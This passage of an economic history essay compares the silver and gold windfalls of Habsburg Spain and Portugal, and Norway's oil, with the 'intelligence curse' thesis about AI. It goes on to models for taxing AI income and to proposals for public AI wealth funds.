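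Drelichman and Voth consider this victory mostly nominal, because the commission never managed to stop the king from spending the money as he liked. Still, he had needed the cities' agreement to raise the money. The Cortes had real influence over how much tax Castilians paid, but very little over which wars the taxes funded.

### How silver changed the bargain

Most of the crown's revenue came from sources other than silver, so Drelichman and Voth think silver's main effect came through borrowing. Bankers lent more readily to a king with a large income of his own, so he could start a war without asking the Cortes for money. When the debt became too large, he suspended payments and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. By then the army was already in the field, and a refusal could mean defeat.

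They make the argument without numbers, but an example with invented ones shows why the order of events matters. Suppose a war will cost 10 million ducats and the cities think victory is worth only 4 million to them. If the king asks them to pay in advance, they refuse and there is no war. Now suppose he can borrow 5 million against future silver and begin fighting. When the money runs out, defeat would cost the cities 8 million in damage and lost trade, so they pay the remaining 5 million, although they would have preferred no war.

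Drelichman and Voth argue that Philip could not have done this without silver, because no banker would have lent to him in the hope that the Cortes would later have to grant taxes to cover the debt. Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue without security, and neither did Charles V before the silver arrived. By 1598 Philip's juros alone amounted to seven times his revenue. This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the limit applied to unsecured loans, whereas specific taxes backed the juros. But the bankers' short-term loans did depend on silver, and armies could not have fought in Flanders without those loans.

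The evidence suggests but does not prove that silver encouraged war. During Charles V's reign, short-term borrowing and treasure imports rose almost in step. But both were growing for most of that time, and his wars would have increased his demand for loans anyway. Only two cases support the claim that the king could present the Cortes with a bill it dared not refuse, and in the second the Cortes got something in return.

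Silver also made Philip need the Cortes more, because it helped him begin wars that it could not fully pay for. Between 1585 and 1596, silver covered only about a third of his military spending. After a default, he also needed taxes approved by the Cortes to back most of the new juros.

### The problem of timing

The dates do not fit the claim that silver weakened the Cortes by making the king independent. If that claim were right, the Cortes should have been weakest when silver was most important to the king, and should have recovered as silver income shrank.

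| Years | Silver's share of crown revenue | What happened to the Cortes |
|---|---|---|
| 1550–1575 | About 15% | It resisted a tripling of the sales tax |
| 1587–1596 | About 25%, after a peak of 29% in 1587–89 | It attached conditions to the *millones* and set up a commission to enforce them |
| Seventeenth century | About 11% | It sent its last petitions for new laws in 1617, lost control of the commission from the 1620s and met only for ceremonies after 1663 |

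Castile's dependence on silver was moderate even at its peak. In 2000–2003, oil and gas provided 24 percent of government revenue in Norway, 31 percent in Indonesia and 82 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Drelichman and Voth use for comparison.

The Cortes was not weak by the standards of the time. It sat almost continuously under Philip II and his son, though frequent meetings don't prove much, because a king might call a parliament only when he wanted money. But the English Parliament did not refuse any request for extraordinary taxes in the two centuries before 1600, and for much of the sixteenth century it granted them more often than the Cortes did. In the late sixteenth century, the Cortes was also better than Parliament at turning petitions into law. Castile's kings needed its consent to change the silver coinage, while Henry VIII could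 debase England's as he pleased.

These counts are imperfect, because a king who expects a refusal may not ask, and a petition about a local bridge counts as much as one about taxation. Still, they make it hard to believe that Castile's taxpayers had already lost their power by 1600. The English and Castilian parliaments clearly diverged only in the mid-seventeenth century, when England's gained power through a civil war and Castile's stopped meeting.

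Drelichman and Voth, who defend the resource-curse explanation, argue that the political arrangements of the silver years outlasted the silver. The wars left large debts, and when silver income fell, seventeenth-century kings had to find the money elsewhere. That gave them a strong reason to remove a commission that might obstruct them. They began to pack it with their own men in the 1620s. In 1647, as the crown went bankrupt again, its Council of Finance absorbed the commission. By then the crown was also forcing people to buy juros.

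This is plausible, but it differs from the original argument because the king now overrides taxpayers when he runs short of money, rather than ignoring them because he has other income. An expensive war could have left the same debts however he had paid for its first year, and other kings fought expensive wars without silver. The theory also becomes hard to test if both plentiful and scarce silver can weaken a parliament.

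There is fairly good evidence that silver helped Philip II go to war before asking for taxes, but much weaker evidence that it destroyed the Cortes.

### The intelligence curse

The same theory is behind a well-known warning about AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because those people are useful to them. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a company pays its engineers well because it can't make its product without them. If AI does the work instead, these investments stop paying off.

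They expect this to happen in stages. Companies first use AI in place of junior staff, then automate more senior jobs. Eventually AI outperforms even exceptionally talented people, so nobody can rise through ability. Income then depends on owning capital, natural resources or AI itself. Governments and companies that earn their money this way lose their incentives to look after everyone else, and most people lose their power, either gradually or suddenly.

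Drago and Laine argue that a government that no longer gains from an educated population has less reason to pay human teachers, even though parents may well prefer them. This is their answer to the common objection that people will always want some work done by humans.

Their main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil and minerals. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and between 1995 and 2014 each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman spent heavily on public services, and deaths among its young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

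The comparison shows that a government with plenty of oil money can treat its people very badly, but does not always do so. Eibl and Hertog think that some rulers spend on welfare because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that such fear would protect people for long. A ruler can go back to repression, and AI surveillance would make a revolt easier to detect and stop.

The statistical evidence is also mixed. Drelichman and Voth reproduce a comparison of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, which found that countries exporting more raw materials relative to their output grew more slowly. When Halvor Mehlum and colleagues divided the countries by the quality of their institutions, the pattern held only where institutions were weak. These findings concern economic growth, and an early study that looked for an effect of resources on the efficiency of government found none.

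Some economists doubt that the resource curse exists. A 2009 paper by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, discussed in the Global Anticorruption Blog post *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, challenges the link between resource wealth and slow growth and finds no consistent effect on institutions. If they are right, the average oil country offers little support for the intelligence curse, although Equatorial Guinea would still be a warning.

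### What critics on LessWrong said

The essays drew many replies on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. One reader did not believe the standard account of the resource curse and thought that Norway and Congo, two of the essays' examples, differed in too many ways to teach anything. The reply cited scholars who explain the curse through governments' sources of income. One of them, Miguel Centeno, argues that silver and willing bankers let the kings of Habsburg Spain avoid taxing their provinces more effectively. He also describes how Peru, which exported valuable guano (bird droppings used as fertilizer), abolished a tax in 1855 and borrowed heavily.

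These cases make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how often it operates. Spain's history also supports only part of the claim, since Philip II greatly raised Castile's taxes.

Other readers questioned whether AI resembles oil. An oil field keeps its value if the owner does nothing, whereas an AI company has to keep spending on better models or lose its customers. This has been right so far, since competition has driven down the price of any given quality of work and OpenAI still loses money. But some of the income that AI developers fail to keep goes to chip makers and landowners, who might depend no more on ordinary workers than the developers do. The reader who drew the contrast with oil did not find it reassuring either, since companies under this much competition might care even less about people than a comfortable monopoly would.

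A more hopeful argument is that AI could make it very cheap to look after people. Giving $20,000 a year to 100 million people would cost $2 trillion. That is nearly 7 percent of annual output of $30 trillion, but less than 1 percent if output grows tenfold. A few generous owners or a modest tax might then be enough to fund this. The calculation assumes stable prices, but land or electricity could become much more expensive. People who live on these payments would also depend on the goodwill of whoever makes them.

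Several critics thought that Drago and Laine were worried about the wrong danger. They argued that an AI able to do every job could also help build weapons, and that people might lose control of it before mass unemployment had any political effect. Another critic expected AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying to matter sooner than slow changes in economic incentives. The reply was that incentives can take effect quickly when technology changes quickly, that their effects often appear all at once in a crisis, and that leaders who foresee the change may act early. A coup is also easier, according to the reply, if the economy no longer depends on the population.

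The two dangers are connected in this way, but they call for different precautions. A law that protected jobs would do little to stop a coup.

### Taxing work and taxing AI

Assessing the risk of any such curse starts with how much governments now depend on workers. In the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income taxes and social security contributions raise nearly half of all tax revenue. In the United States they raise about four fifths of federal revenue. Most of this money comes from pay, though some comes from interest, rents and profits. Taxes on company profits made up only 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching these shares. They would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI and related companies provided a third or more of revenue, as oil or mining does in some countries.

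The effect on the budget depends heavily on growth. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and all other income at 15 percent, and AI reduces wages from 60 percent of national income to 20 percent.

| | Before AI | After AI, no growth | After AI, income doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Tax on other income | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 18 | 36 |
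| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% | 33% |

In the last column, the government has 50% more revenue and depends far less on workers, which is the position Drago and Laine fear. In the middle column, it also depends less on workers, but it has lost a quarter of its revenue just when more people need help.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, focuses on the second problem. He describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which income tax revenue falls sharply while demand for welfare payments rises. The government then has to "strike a deal" with AI companies to collect more from them, and in return the companies gain a say in what the government pays for.

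Taxing AI companies would put them in the position of the Cortes. Philip received his silver tax directly, and the people who mined the silver had no part in the negotiations. Modern governments own few of the companies that earn money from AI, so they have to tax them. Big taxpayers can bargain, threaten to move or refuse to cooperate. Ordinary people might lose influence here too, but to companies rather than to an independent state.

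AI income also differs from silver in its source. Silver reached Castile from across an ocean, and the crown could count and tax it at one port. Much of AI companies' income comes from firms and households in their own country. If wages collapsed, many of those customers would have less to spend, and AI sales might fall. Drago and Laine reply that companies and the very rich could trade mainly with one another. This is possible, but the economy would have to be quite different from today's, where most businesses that buy AI still sell to people who live on wages or pensions.

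A small country that hosted data centers for foreign customers would be much closer to Habsburg Castile. Its government could tax a few large sites and would not need its own citizens to buy anything. Carvalho expects countries that mainly import AI to struggle to tax American companies, which can reduce their local profits by charging subsidiaries for the use of patents and software held in a tax haven. The government of such a country would lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, which would leave it poor and still dependent on its people.

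Carvalho's predictions depend partly on how many companies can build the best AI. He thought the chance of a market open to many companies had risen a lot in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. If anyone can run advanced AI at low cost, developers have less power over governments. Companies that sell applications built on those models might still dominate, as Google and Amazon came to dominate internet business.

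For now, AI income is nowhere near replacing taxes on work. The US government collects more than $5 trillion a year. To match silver's share of Philip's revenue, taxes on AI would have to bring in about $1.25 trillion, or 25 times OpenAI's annual sales in late 2026.

### Votes and courts without economic leverage

People have political rights that do not depend on what they earn. Retired people do little paid work, yet in rich democracies they receive pensions and medical care, partly because they vote. This suggests that a population without jobs could vote for a share of AI income. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete, since working people pay for most pensions and expect to receive them later.

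Drago and Laine agree that a strong democracy might protect its citizens. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly strong democracies did not. A reader on LessWrong objected that democracy itself depends on governments needing many workers and soldiers. Carvalho similarly argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries agreed to share wealth and power because strikes and riots threatened their safety and factories; strikes would not threaten them if machines did the work.

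Castile offers some support for this pessimism about formal rights. The *millones* agreements gave the cities a legal claim to supervise the king, but he got around it by appointing his own people to the commission. The crown stopped calling the Cortes for anything but ceremonies, and so didn't have to abolish it. Royal courts could not be much of a check either, because the king could appoint and dismiss their judges as he wished.

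But in the seventeenth century silver provided a smaller part of the Castilian crown's revenue than before, and the crown badly needed taxpayers' money. The taxpayers still lost their assembly, so Castile is a poor example of taxpayers who had become unnecessary. Being useful to a government evidently does not guarantee people a voice in it. They also need a way to refuse together, and separate cities could find it hard to hold out against a king who dealt with them one at a time.

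Modern democracies have stronger protections than Castile did, including regular elections and, in many countries, judges whom the government cannot easily remove. Carvalho wants to strengthen them by choosing some legislators by lot from the whole population, which would make it harder for rich companies to influence who holds office. He also wants competition authorities to limit companies' control over the economy, even when consumers pay low prices. Neither measure depends on people having jobs, but a government would have to adopt them while voters still had the power to insist on them.

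### Soldiers and tax collectors

The most worrying difference from silver is that AI might eventually do the work of the state itself. Rulers could hire soldiers with silver, but the soldiers still had their own interests. When Philip could not pay his troops in Flanders, they mutinied, sacked Antwerp and turned much of the Low Countries against him. Modern soldiers and police have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. Weapons run by AI would need no wages and might follow any order from whoever controlled them.

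Officials have similar power. In 1574 the cities could resist Philip's demands because he needed them to collect his taxes. An AI system that recorded every sale and calculated the tax would have made his threat to collect the full 10 percent much more credible, and might have given him more control than any amount of silver.

There is already some evidence that AI can help governments prevent protests. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress later unrest. Those governments still need police to act on what the cameras show, so the technology has strengthened their forces without replacing them.

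The same tools can also serve taxpayers. A legislature could use AI to follow public spending in far more detail than the *millones* commission could, and to notice quickly when a government diverted money. The legislature would need access to the accounts and the authority to stop payments. The commission had such authority in theory, but the king's officials controlled the money once the cities handed it over.

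## Portugal's gold and Norway's oil: when a windfall does harm

We can't tell from Spain alone whether a windfall usually does harm, because so much else went wrong there. Its neighbor Portugal also had one. Around 1694, adventurers found gold in what is now Minas Gerais, Brazil, and by 1705 the mining towns may have held 50,000 prospectors and enslaved workers. Portugal's income per person was still high for western Europe in 1750, but a century later it was the lowest in the region.

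### Brazilian gold

*The Cross of Gold* (Kedrosky and Palma 2021, revised 2025) argues that the gold was to blame. Brazil produced about 4 tons of gold a year in the first two decades of the eighteenth century and 14 tons a year around 1750. More than 80 percent of it went to Portugal, where gold imports usually equaled about 5 percent of national income until 1770, with peaks of 7 percent. Spain's imports of American silver were about as large relative to its national income.

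They tested for Dutch disease with prices from the accounts of hospitals, convents and the University of Coimbra. Their traded goods were linen, candles, wheat, wine and olive oil, and their non-traded goods were charcoal, soap, eggs, meat and hens. Between about 1700 and 1720, the price of the non-traded goods relative to the traded ones rose by over 30 percent. In 1800 this relative price was still about 20 percent higher than in 1694.

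That rise is nearly twice the largest one Drelichman found in Spain, although the windfalls were of similar size, so spending probably doesn't explain all of it. Thousands of Portuguese left for Brazil every year, by some estimates as many as 10,000, and a shortage of workers raises the price of non-traded goods whether or not anyone spends gold on them. With only five goods in each group, one unusual price can also move the result. Much of the later recovery came from wheat, which became expensive because the population grew and harvests did not.

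Portugal had industry before the gold windfall. In the 1670s the Count of Ericeira gave large workshops monopolies and brought in English technicians, and by 1680 Portuguese weavers were supplying the country and its colonies and selling cloth in Castile. By the early 1750s every factory had failed except a few that depended on heavy subsidies. Imports from England had more than tripled since 1700, while exports to England had fallen by a third from their peak in 1720.

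The Methuen Treaty of 1703 is an obvious rival explanation. Under the treaty, England favored Portuguese wine over French, and Portugal admitted English cloth at a duty of 23 percent. Kedrosky and Palma reply that Portugal had already promised this rate in a secret clause of 1654. This reply is weak because Portuguese customs officers had not applied the clause, so English merchants probably did pay less after 1703. A better reply is that Portugal's trade deficit shrank along with the gold in the 1770s, while the treaty was still in force.

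The Portuguese Cortes never met in the eighteenth century. This fits the political resource curse better than the history of Castile, where the Cortes lost its power as silver income shrank. But the meetings stopped before most of the gold arrived, so gold could explain this only if kings were acting on income they expected. João V spent much of his gold income on a huge palace-convent at Mafra and a lavish embassy to the Pope. The Marquis of Pombal, who ran the government from about 1755 to 1777, expelled the Jesuits and reorganized the schools. Portugal had about 20,000 pupils before these changes and did not have as many again until the 1930s.

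To estimate the total effect, Kedrosky and Palma built a synthetic Portugal from other European countries, matched to the real one in the decades before 1694. The results look much like those for Spain:

| | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly windfall, share of national income | About 6% | About 5%, at most 7% |
| Rise in relative price of non-traded goods | 5–17%, by region | Over 30% |
| Income per person during the boom | 12% above synthetic Spain, 1550–1600 | Above synthetic Portugal around 1750 |
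| Income per person later | About 40% below in 1750 | Over 40% below in 1800 |

As in the Spanish case, the comparison can't separate the effects of the windfall from those of the country's other misfortunes, such as the earthquake that destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755. The income data are also shaky for the early years. Kedrosky and Palma put income per person above 1,200 dollars (at 1990 prices) in the early 1690s but at 830 dollars in 1700, and that fall would have come before the gold could do much harm.

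The 40 percent may also be too high. In the same study, total output ends up more than 200 percent below its counterfactual. Output can't fall short by more than 100 percent, so that gap must be in index points. If the income figure is also in points, the Portuguese of 1800 were roughly a quarter to a third poorer than they would have been without the gold.

The Portuguese study is also not a fully independent test of the Spanish result. Palma is an author of both studies, and Kedrosky and Palma thank Charotti for help. Both studies use synthetic control, draw on several of the same countries, and estimate how the first receiver would have done as a second receiver. Spain is one of the countries available for the mix compared with Portugal. The Portuguese price records are new evidence and strengthen the case for Dutch disease, but the size of the long-run loss is about as uncertain as it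 was.

### What Norway did with its oil

Norway found a large oil field in the North Sea in 1969. Its government came to depend on oil and gas about as much as Philip II had depended on silver. Norway stayed democratic and became one of the richest countries in the world.

Part of the difference is who received the money. The Norwegian state owns the oil under the seabed, taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and holds large stakes in the fields. Brazilian gold mostly belonged to private people, so even a thrifty Portuguese king could not have saved most of it. About 2,300 private owners shared the cargoes of the yearly fleets.

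Norway did not save at first either. In the 1970s its government borrowed against oil income it had yet to earn, like the Spaniards in Drelichman's model. Parliament set up the oil fund in 1990, but the first deposit came only in 1996. The fund receives the state's net income from oil and gas and invests it abroad, which keeps the money from driving up Norwegian wages and the exchange rate. By the end of 2025 it held about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and over half of that came from investment returns.

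Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, only what the oil fund is expected to earn after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. If oil brings in $10 billion one year, the government adds it to the fund and spends about $300 million more a year from then on. A sudden fall in the oil price therefore has little effect on schools or pensions.

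Parliament could abandon the rule at any time but hasn't, partly because of institutions older than the oil. Norway had a constitution from 1814, ministers who answered to parliament from 1884, and votes for women on the same terms as men from 1913. Its officials also had practice in bargaining over natural resources. Early in the twentieth century, they let private companies build hydroelectric plants on condition that the plants later passed to the state. A country that could keep such a rule might well have managed without one, so it is hard to say how much credit the fund deserves.

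### How common is the curse?

The economist Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993, and Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, calls the idea "familiar though controversial". The main evidence for it is a correlation. Using data from 113 countries for 1970–2024, Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, estimates that countries where fuels and minerals made up half of exports grew 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than countries that exported none. Frankel puts the cumulative loss at 49 percent, which seems to come from adding up the yearly differences. Compounding them would leave the economy about 38 percent smaller.

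But a resource's share of exports is a poor measure of a windfall. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year, and one also exports $90 billion of machinery while the other exports nothing else. Oil is 10 percent of the first country's exports and 100 percent of the second's, although the windfall is the same. A country whose factories failed for some other reason will look dependent on oil, and oil will seem to have caused its slow growth. This makes Alexeev and Conrad's doubts about the curse easier to understand.

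Frankel accepts the correlation but doubts that the curse explains what is happening in the United States. Krugman had calculated that the boom in oil and gas from fracking left American manufacturing about 10 percent smaller, with 1.3 million fewer jobs, than it would otherwise have been. Such a shift does lasting damage if manufacturing becomes more productive with experience and oil extraction doesn't. Frankel answers that American farming and mining also made enormous gains in productivity, with federal support for research, and did not hold manufacturing back. He says the same of Australia, Norway and Chile, and thinks the outcome depends on the rule of law, checks on the executive, economic stability and support for research.

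A few successful countries show that a windfall need not ruin a country, which agrees with Mehlum's finding that growth suffered only where institutions were weak. They can't show that resources are harmless on average, and Frankel doesn't estimate how these countries would have done without their resources. Portugal's history is a warning against relying too much on good institutions, because its own did not last through the gold boom. According to Kedrosky and Palma, the Cortes limited the king's power until the late seventeenth century, and Portuguese institutions were then about as good as England's had been before its civil war.

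### Public ownership of AI companies

Several proposals would give the public a share of AI income through a fund like Norway's. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls early and exploratory, including a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). In June 2026, President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly favored having the leading companies each hand over 5 percent of their shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). The British member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

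Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a June 2026 bill that would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies in a one-time tax (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office). Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5 percent dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

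The sum is right for about 340 million people, but the companies would need the cash to pay it as a dividend. If the other shareholders received the same dividend, the total would be $700 billion a year, or 14 times OpenAI's annual revenue. The commission could sell shares instead, but the fund would shrink unless share prices kept rising. Under Norway's 3 percent rule, $7 trillion would provide about $620 per person a year. A 5 percent stake in the same companies, as in Altman's idea, would provide about $60.

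Norway exchanged its oil for small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, whereas Sanders's fund would start with all its money in one industry. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in their value. The government would owe nothing, but the dividends would fall, possibly in the same slump that put people out of work.

Ownership also gives a government a reason to want high AI profits, even when it should be regulating the companies that make them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A state funded by dividends would also depend less on its citizens' work, which is the condition that gives rise to the intelligence curse. Paying the dividends directly to citizens should reduce that danger,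 since voters would notice at once if the money stopped.

A stake does have one practical advantage over a tax on profits, which is that a company losing money can still hand over shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

### A formal model of taxing AI

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would do the least harm as machines take over work. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although Anthropic had no input into the analysis, according to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*.) Output in their model is

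Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labor, A is productivity and α is capital's share of income. People differ in how productive they are and in how much capital they start with. The government can tax wages, consumption and income from capital at constant rates, and it pays everyone the same amount. AI enters as a rise in α.

If ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when their take-home pay falls, the tax on wages that raises the most money, and the revenue it brings in, are

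best rate = 1 / (1 + ε(1−α)), revenue as a share of output = (1−α) / (1 + ε(1−α)).

With ε at one half, the formulas give these figures:

| Labor share | Wage tax that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All taxes in the United States raise about 25 percent of output. If the labor share fell below about 29 percent, a tax on wages alone could not raise that much.

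Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. In the model, a 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Owners of AI pay the consumption tax when they spend, and unlike a tax on income from capital, it doesn't discourage saving. At a return of 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years. A 30 percent tax on the return reduces that to $281, so people who wait to spend pay much more than people who spend now.

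They would therefore tax tokens or robot services only when households buy them, as a sales tax does. They would leave a tax on computing power for a later stage because it would discourage investment. They don't recommend taxing existing wealth directly, even though a one-time wealth tax does no damage in the model, a result that could be cited in support of Sanders's bill. Owners could call such a tax expropriation, and a government that had imposed it once would be tempted to do it again.

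At the later stage, AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and use a growing part of it themselves, leaving too little human consumption to tax. Taxing AI capital is then like harvesting a forest, since whatever people take now can't grow. In a simple case, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent. Even if the capital earned 20 percent a year, people would take only 4 percent of the capital, whereas Norway's rule would let them spend the whole return. This assumes governments could still collect the tax from such AI systems, which may be the hardest part.

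Another model gives a reason to tax AI sooner. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide people into cognitive and manual workers. The government wants to redistribute between them but must keep the better-placed group from working less to qualify for the other group's treatment. While cognitive workers are the better-placed group, AI narrows the pay gap and makes this less tempting, so the government should subsidize AI and tax ordinary machines. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay so much that manual workers are the ones tempted, more AI makes the problem worse, so the government should tax AI and subsidize ordinary machines. A universal basic income doesn't change either result.

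The switch would require officials to know which group they had to worry about and to separate AI from other capital. That separation is difficult because the same chip can run a language model or render a film. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), skeptics of robot taxes have long argued that such taxes are hard to define and administer.

### Profits that can move or disappear

Oil companies can't move the North Sea's oil fields to another country, so Norway can tax most of the profit, and the companies will keep drilling as long as the remainder pays. People could smuggle Brazilian gold, but miners still had to dig it up in Portuguese territory.

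AI profits move between countries more easily. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) separates the return on servers from the markup that a model's owner charges for intellectual property. For illustration, it sets that markup at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. Suppose a country's firms create $100 of such value with a foreign model. If the servers are in that country, its government can tax their owner's income. The $25 markup goes to wherever the developer holds the rights to the model. The firms' government can tax the payment as it leaves, but treaties commonly cap such taxes at between a few percent and the mid-teens. At 10 percent, it would collect $2.50.

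Competition could also remove the markup. In the simulation, competition then pushes the net return on capital to zero, which leaves nothing lasting to tax. Jackson and Kanik's model leads to a similar conclusion. When AI companies compete, the gains go to the people who build AI, so the government has to tax their pay to compensate the workers whom AI replaces. The tax rate needed to keep the replaced workers at their old pay rises at first and can later fall as the economy grows, but the rate needed to keep their share of income constant never stops rising. A monopoly's profits are at first too small to cover the workers' losses but later become large enough. The model leaves out the possibility that AI engineers, too, can move abroad.

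Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect income to move from software to the hardware it runs on. Software can spread almost instantly to every available machine, but someone has to build the machines. Once AI could do every essential task, the share of income going to the owners of computers and robots would rise toward 100 percent. Growiec and coauthors therefore favor giving everyone a stake in that capital, or a basic income paid from taxes on it. If foreigners owned a country's machines, the income would leave the country.

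This seems to contradict Korinek and Lockwood's advice against taxing computing power early. Much depends on how much of the income from hardware is rent. A tax on the extra profit from memory chips does little harm if they are expensive because factories can't expand yet, but it means fewer chips if investors need that profit to justify the next factory. The two cases are hard to tell apart. If ten companies each invest $10 billion, nine lose everything and one ends up with $110 billion, the winner's profit looks enormous, but investors as a group have earned only 10 percent.

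The closest equivalent to an oil field may be a site with a large supply of electricity and permission to use it. A government could auction such sites and charge annual rent, as long as builders had no equally good site abroad. Countries without AI companies can also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's fund already does. They pay the market price, so they share in later gains and losses but receive no windfall.

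## England and the Dutch Republic: gains for those who received silver second

A country can also share in another's windfall by selling to it. England and the Dutch Republic mined almost no silver, yet both grew much faster than Spain while American silver was arriving. Palma concludes in *American Precious Metals and their Consequences for Early Modern Europe* that England gained from the metal in both the short and long run, whereas Spain and Portugal gained only in the short run.

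### How silver reached countries without mines

Trade brought most of the silver, since Spaniards paid for their extra imports with it. According to Abad and Palma, French merchants sold Spain textiles, many of which went on to the Americas. The Spanish crown also sent silver to its army in the Low Countries, where soldiers spent their pay on food, clothing and lodging. The Dutch were at war with Spain for most of the years from 1568 to 1648, but many of their merchants kept trading with Spain.

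Smugglers left some of the silver undeclared. Palma (2019), in *The Real Effects of Monetary Expansions*, cites an estimate that undeclared metal made up about 20 percent of the value in shipwrecks where the cargo can be compared with the official register. Privateers, whose governments licensed them to attack enemy ships, took some silver by force, as Piet Heyn did in 1628. English investors formed companies to salvage Spanish wrecks. Trade was a steadier source of silver than these windfalls.

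From 1631 to 1647 the Cottington treaty gave England preferential access to Spanish silver, and the London mint coined part of the silver meant for Spain's army in Flanders. Scientists tested 12 English silver coins from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and found that 50 to 90 percent of the metal in nine of them was Mexican.

### What the extra coin did

England had about £3.5 million in coin in 1600, between £7 million and £10 million at the end of the seventeenth century, and £44 million in 1790. Prices rose by much less, because the economy was growing and needed more coin.

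The value of each coin mattered as well as the number of coins. A mason on 12 pence a day earned little more than a penny an hour, so a gold coin was worth too much for him to buy bread with. Abad and Palma report that by 1630–1670 England had large numbers of coins worth about an hour's wage. Employers could then pay in cash more reliably, which gave people a stronger reason to work for wages and buy goods at market. Households could also pay their taxes in coin, so the government could collect them more easily.

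Coin supported credit too. Estimates collected by Palma show English means of payment other than coin growing from £1 million in 1600 to £10 million in 1688. Merchants accepted a bill because they expected someone to settle it in gold or silver eventually. In the province of Holland, the interest rate on public debt fell from about 8 percent at the start of the seventeenth century to 4 percent in 1655. Silver doesn't fully explain that fall, since Spain had far more of it and still paid about 7 percent on its juros. Holland could also borrow at lower rates because lenders trusted its tax revenue to cover the debt.

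Silver also paid for Asian goods, because Asian merchants wanted it more than anything Europe produced. *Spending a Windfall* (Palma and Silva, 2016) uses a model of the European and Asian economies to estimate that European imports from Asia were up to thirteen times as high as they would have been without the precious metals and the new sea routes. The metals mattered more than the routes in these estimates. European families may have worked more days to afford tea, silk and porcelain, a change historians call the industrious revolution.

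### Palma's estimates for six countries

Like Brzezinski and colleagues in their study of lost fleets, Palma needed changes in the money supply that had nothing to do with Europe's economy, so he used the output of mines rather than mints. He estimated the same kind of equation for England, Holland, Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal between 1531 and 1700, but replaced the lost-silver variable with the logarithm of the ratio of each year's American production of precious metals to Europe's stock.

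This works only if European conditions did not affect how much the mines produced. Palma argues that they didn't, since prospectors found mines largely by luck, and a rich mine was so profitable that small changes in the price of silver hardly mattered. As late as 1677, a former governor of Rio de Janeiro told royal officials that Brazil had no gold. Palma also found that weather shocks to European output did not change later mining in America.

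When American production was 10 percent higher relative to the European stock, output was up to 0.9 percent higher six to nine years later. (Abad and Palma attribute this effect to a 1 percent increase, but the published article, Palma (2022), gives 10 percent.) After six years, total spending had risen about 1.5 percent but prices only 0.8 percent. Because prices were slow to rise, the extra money bought more goods.

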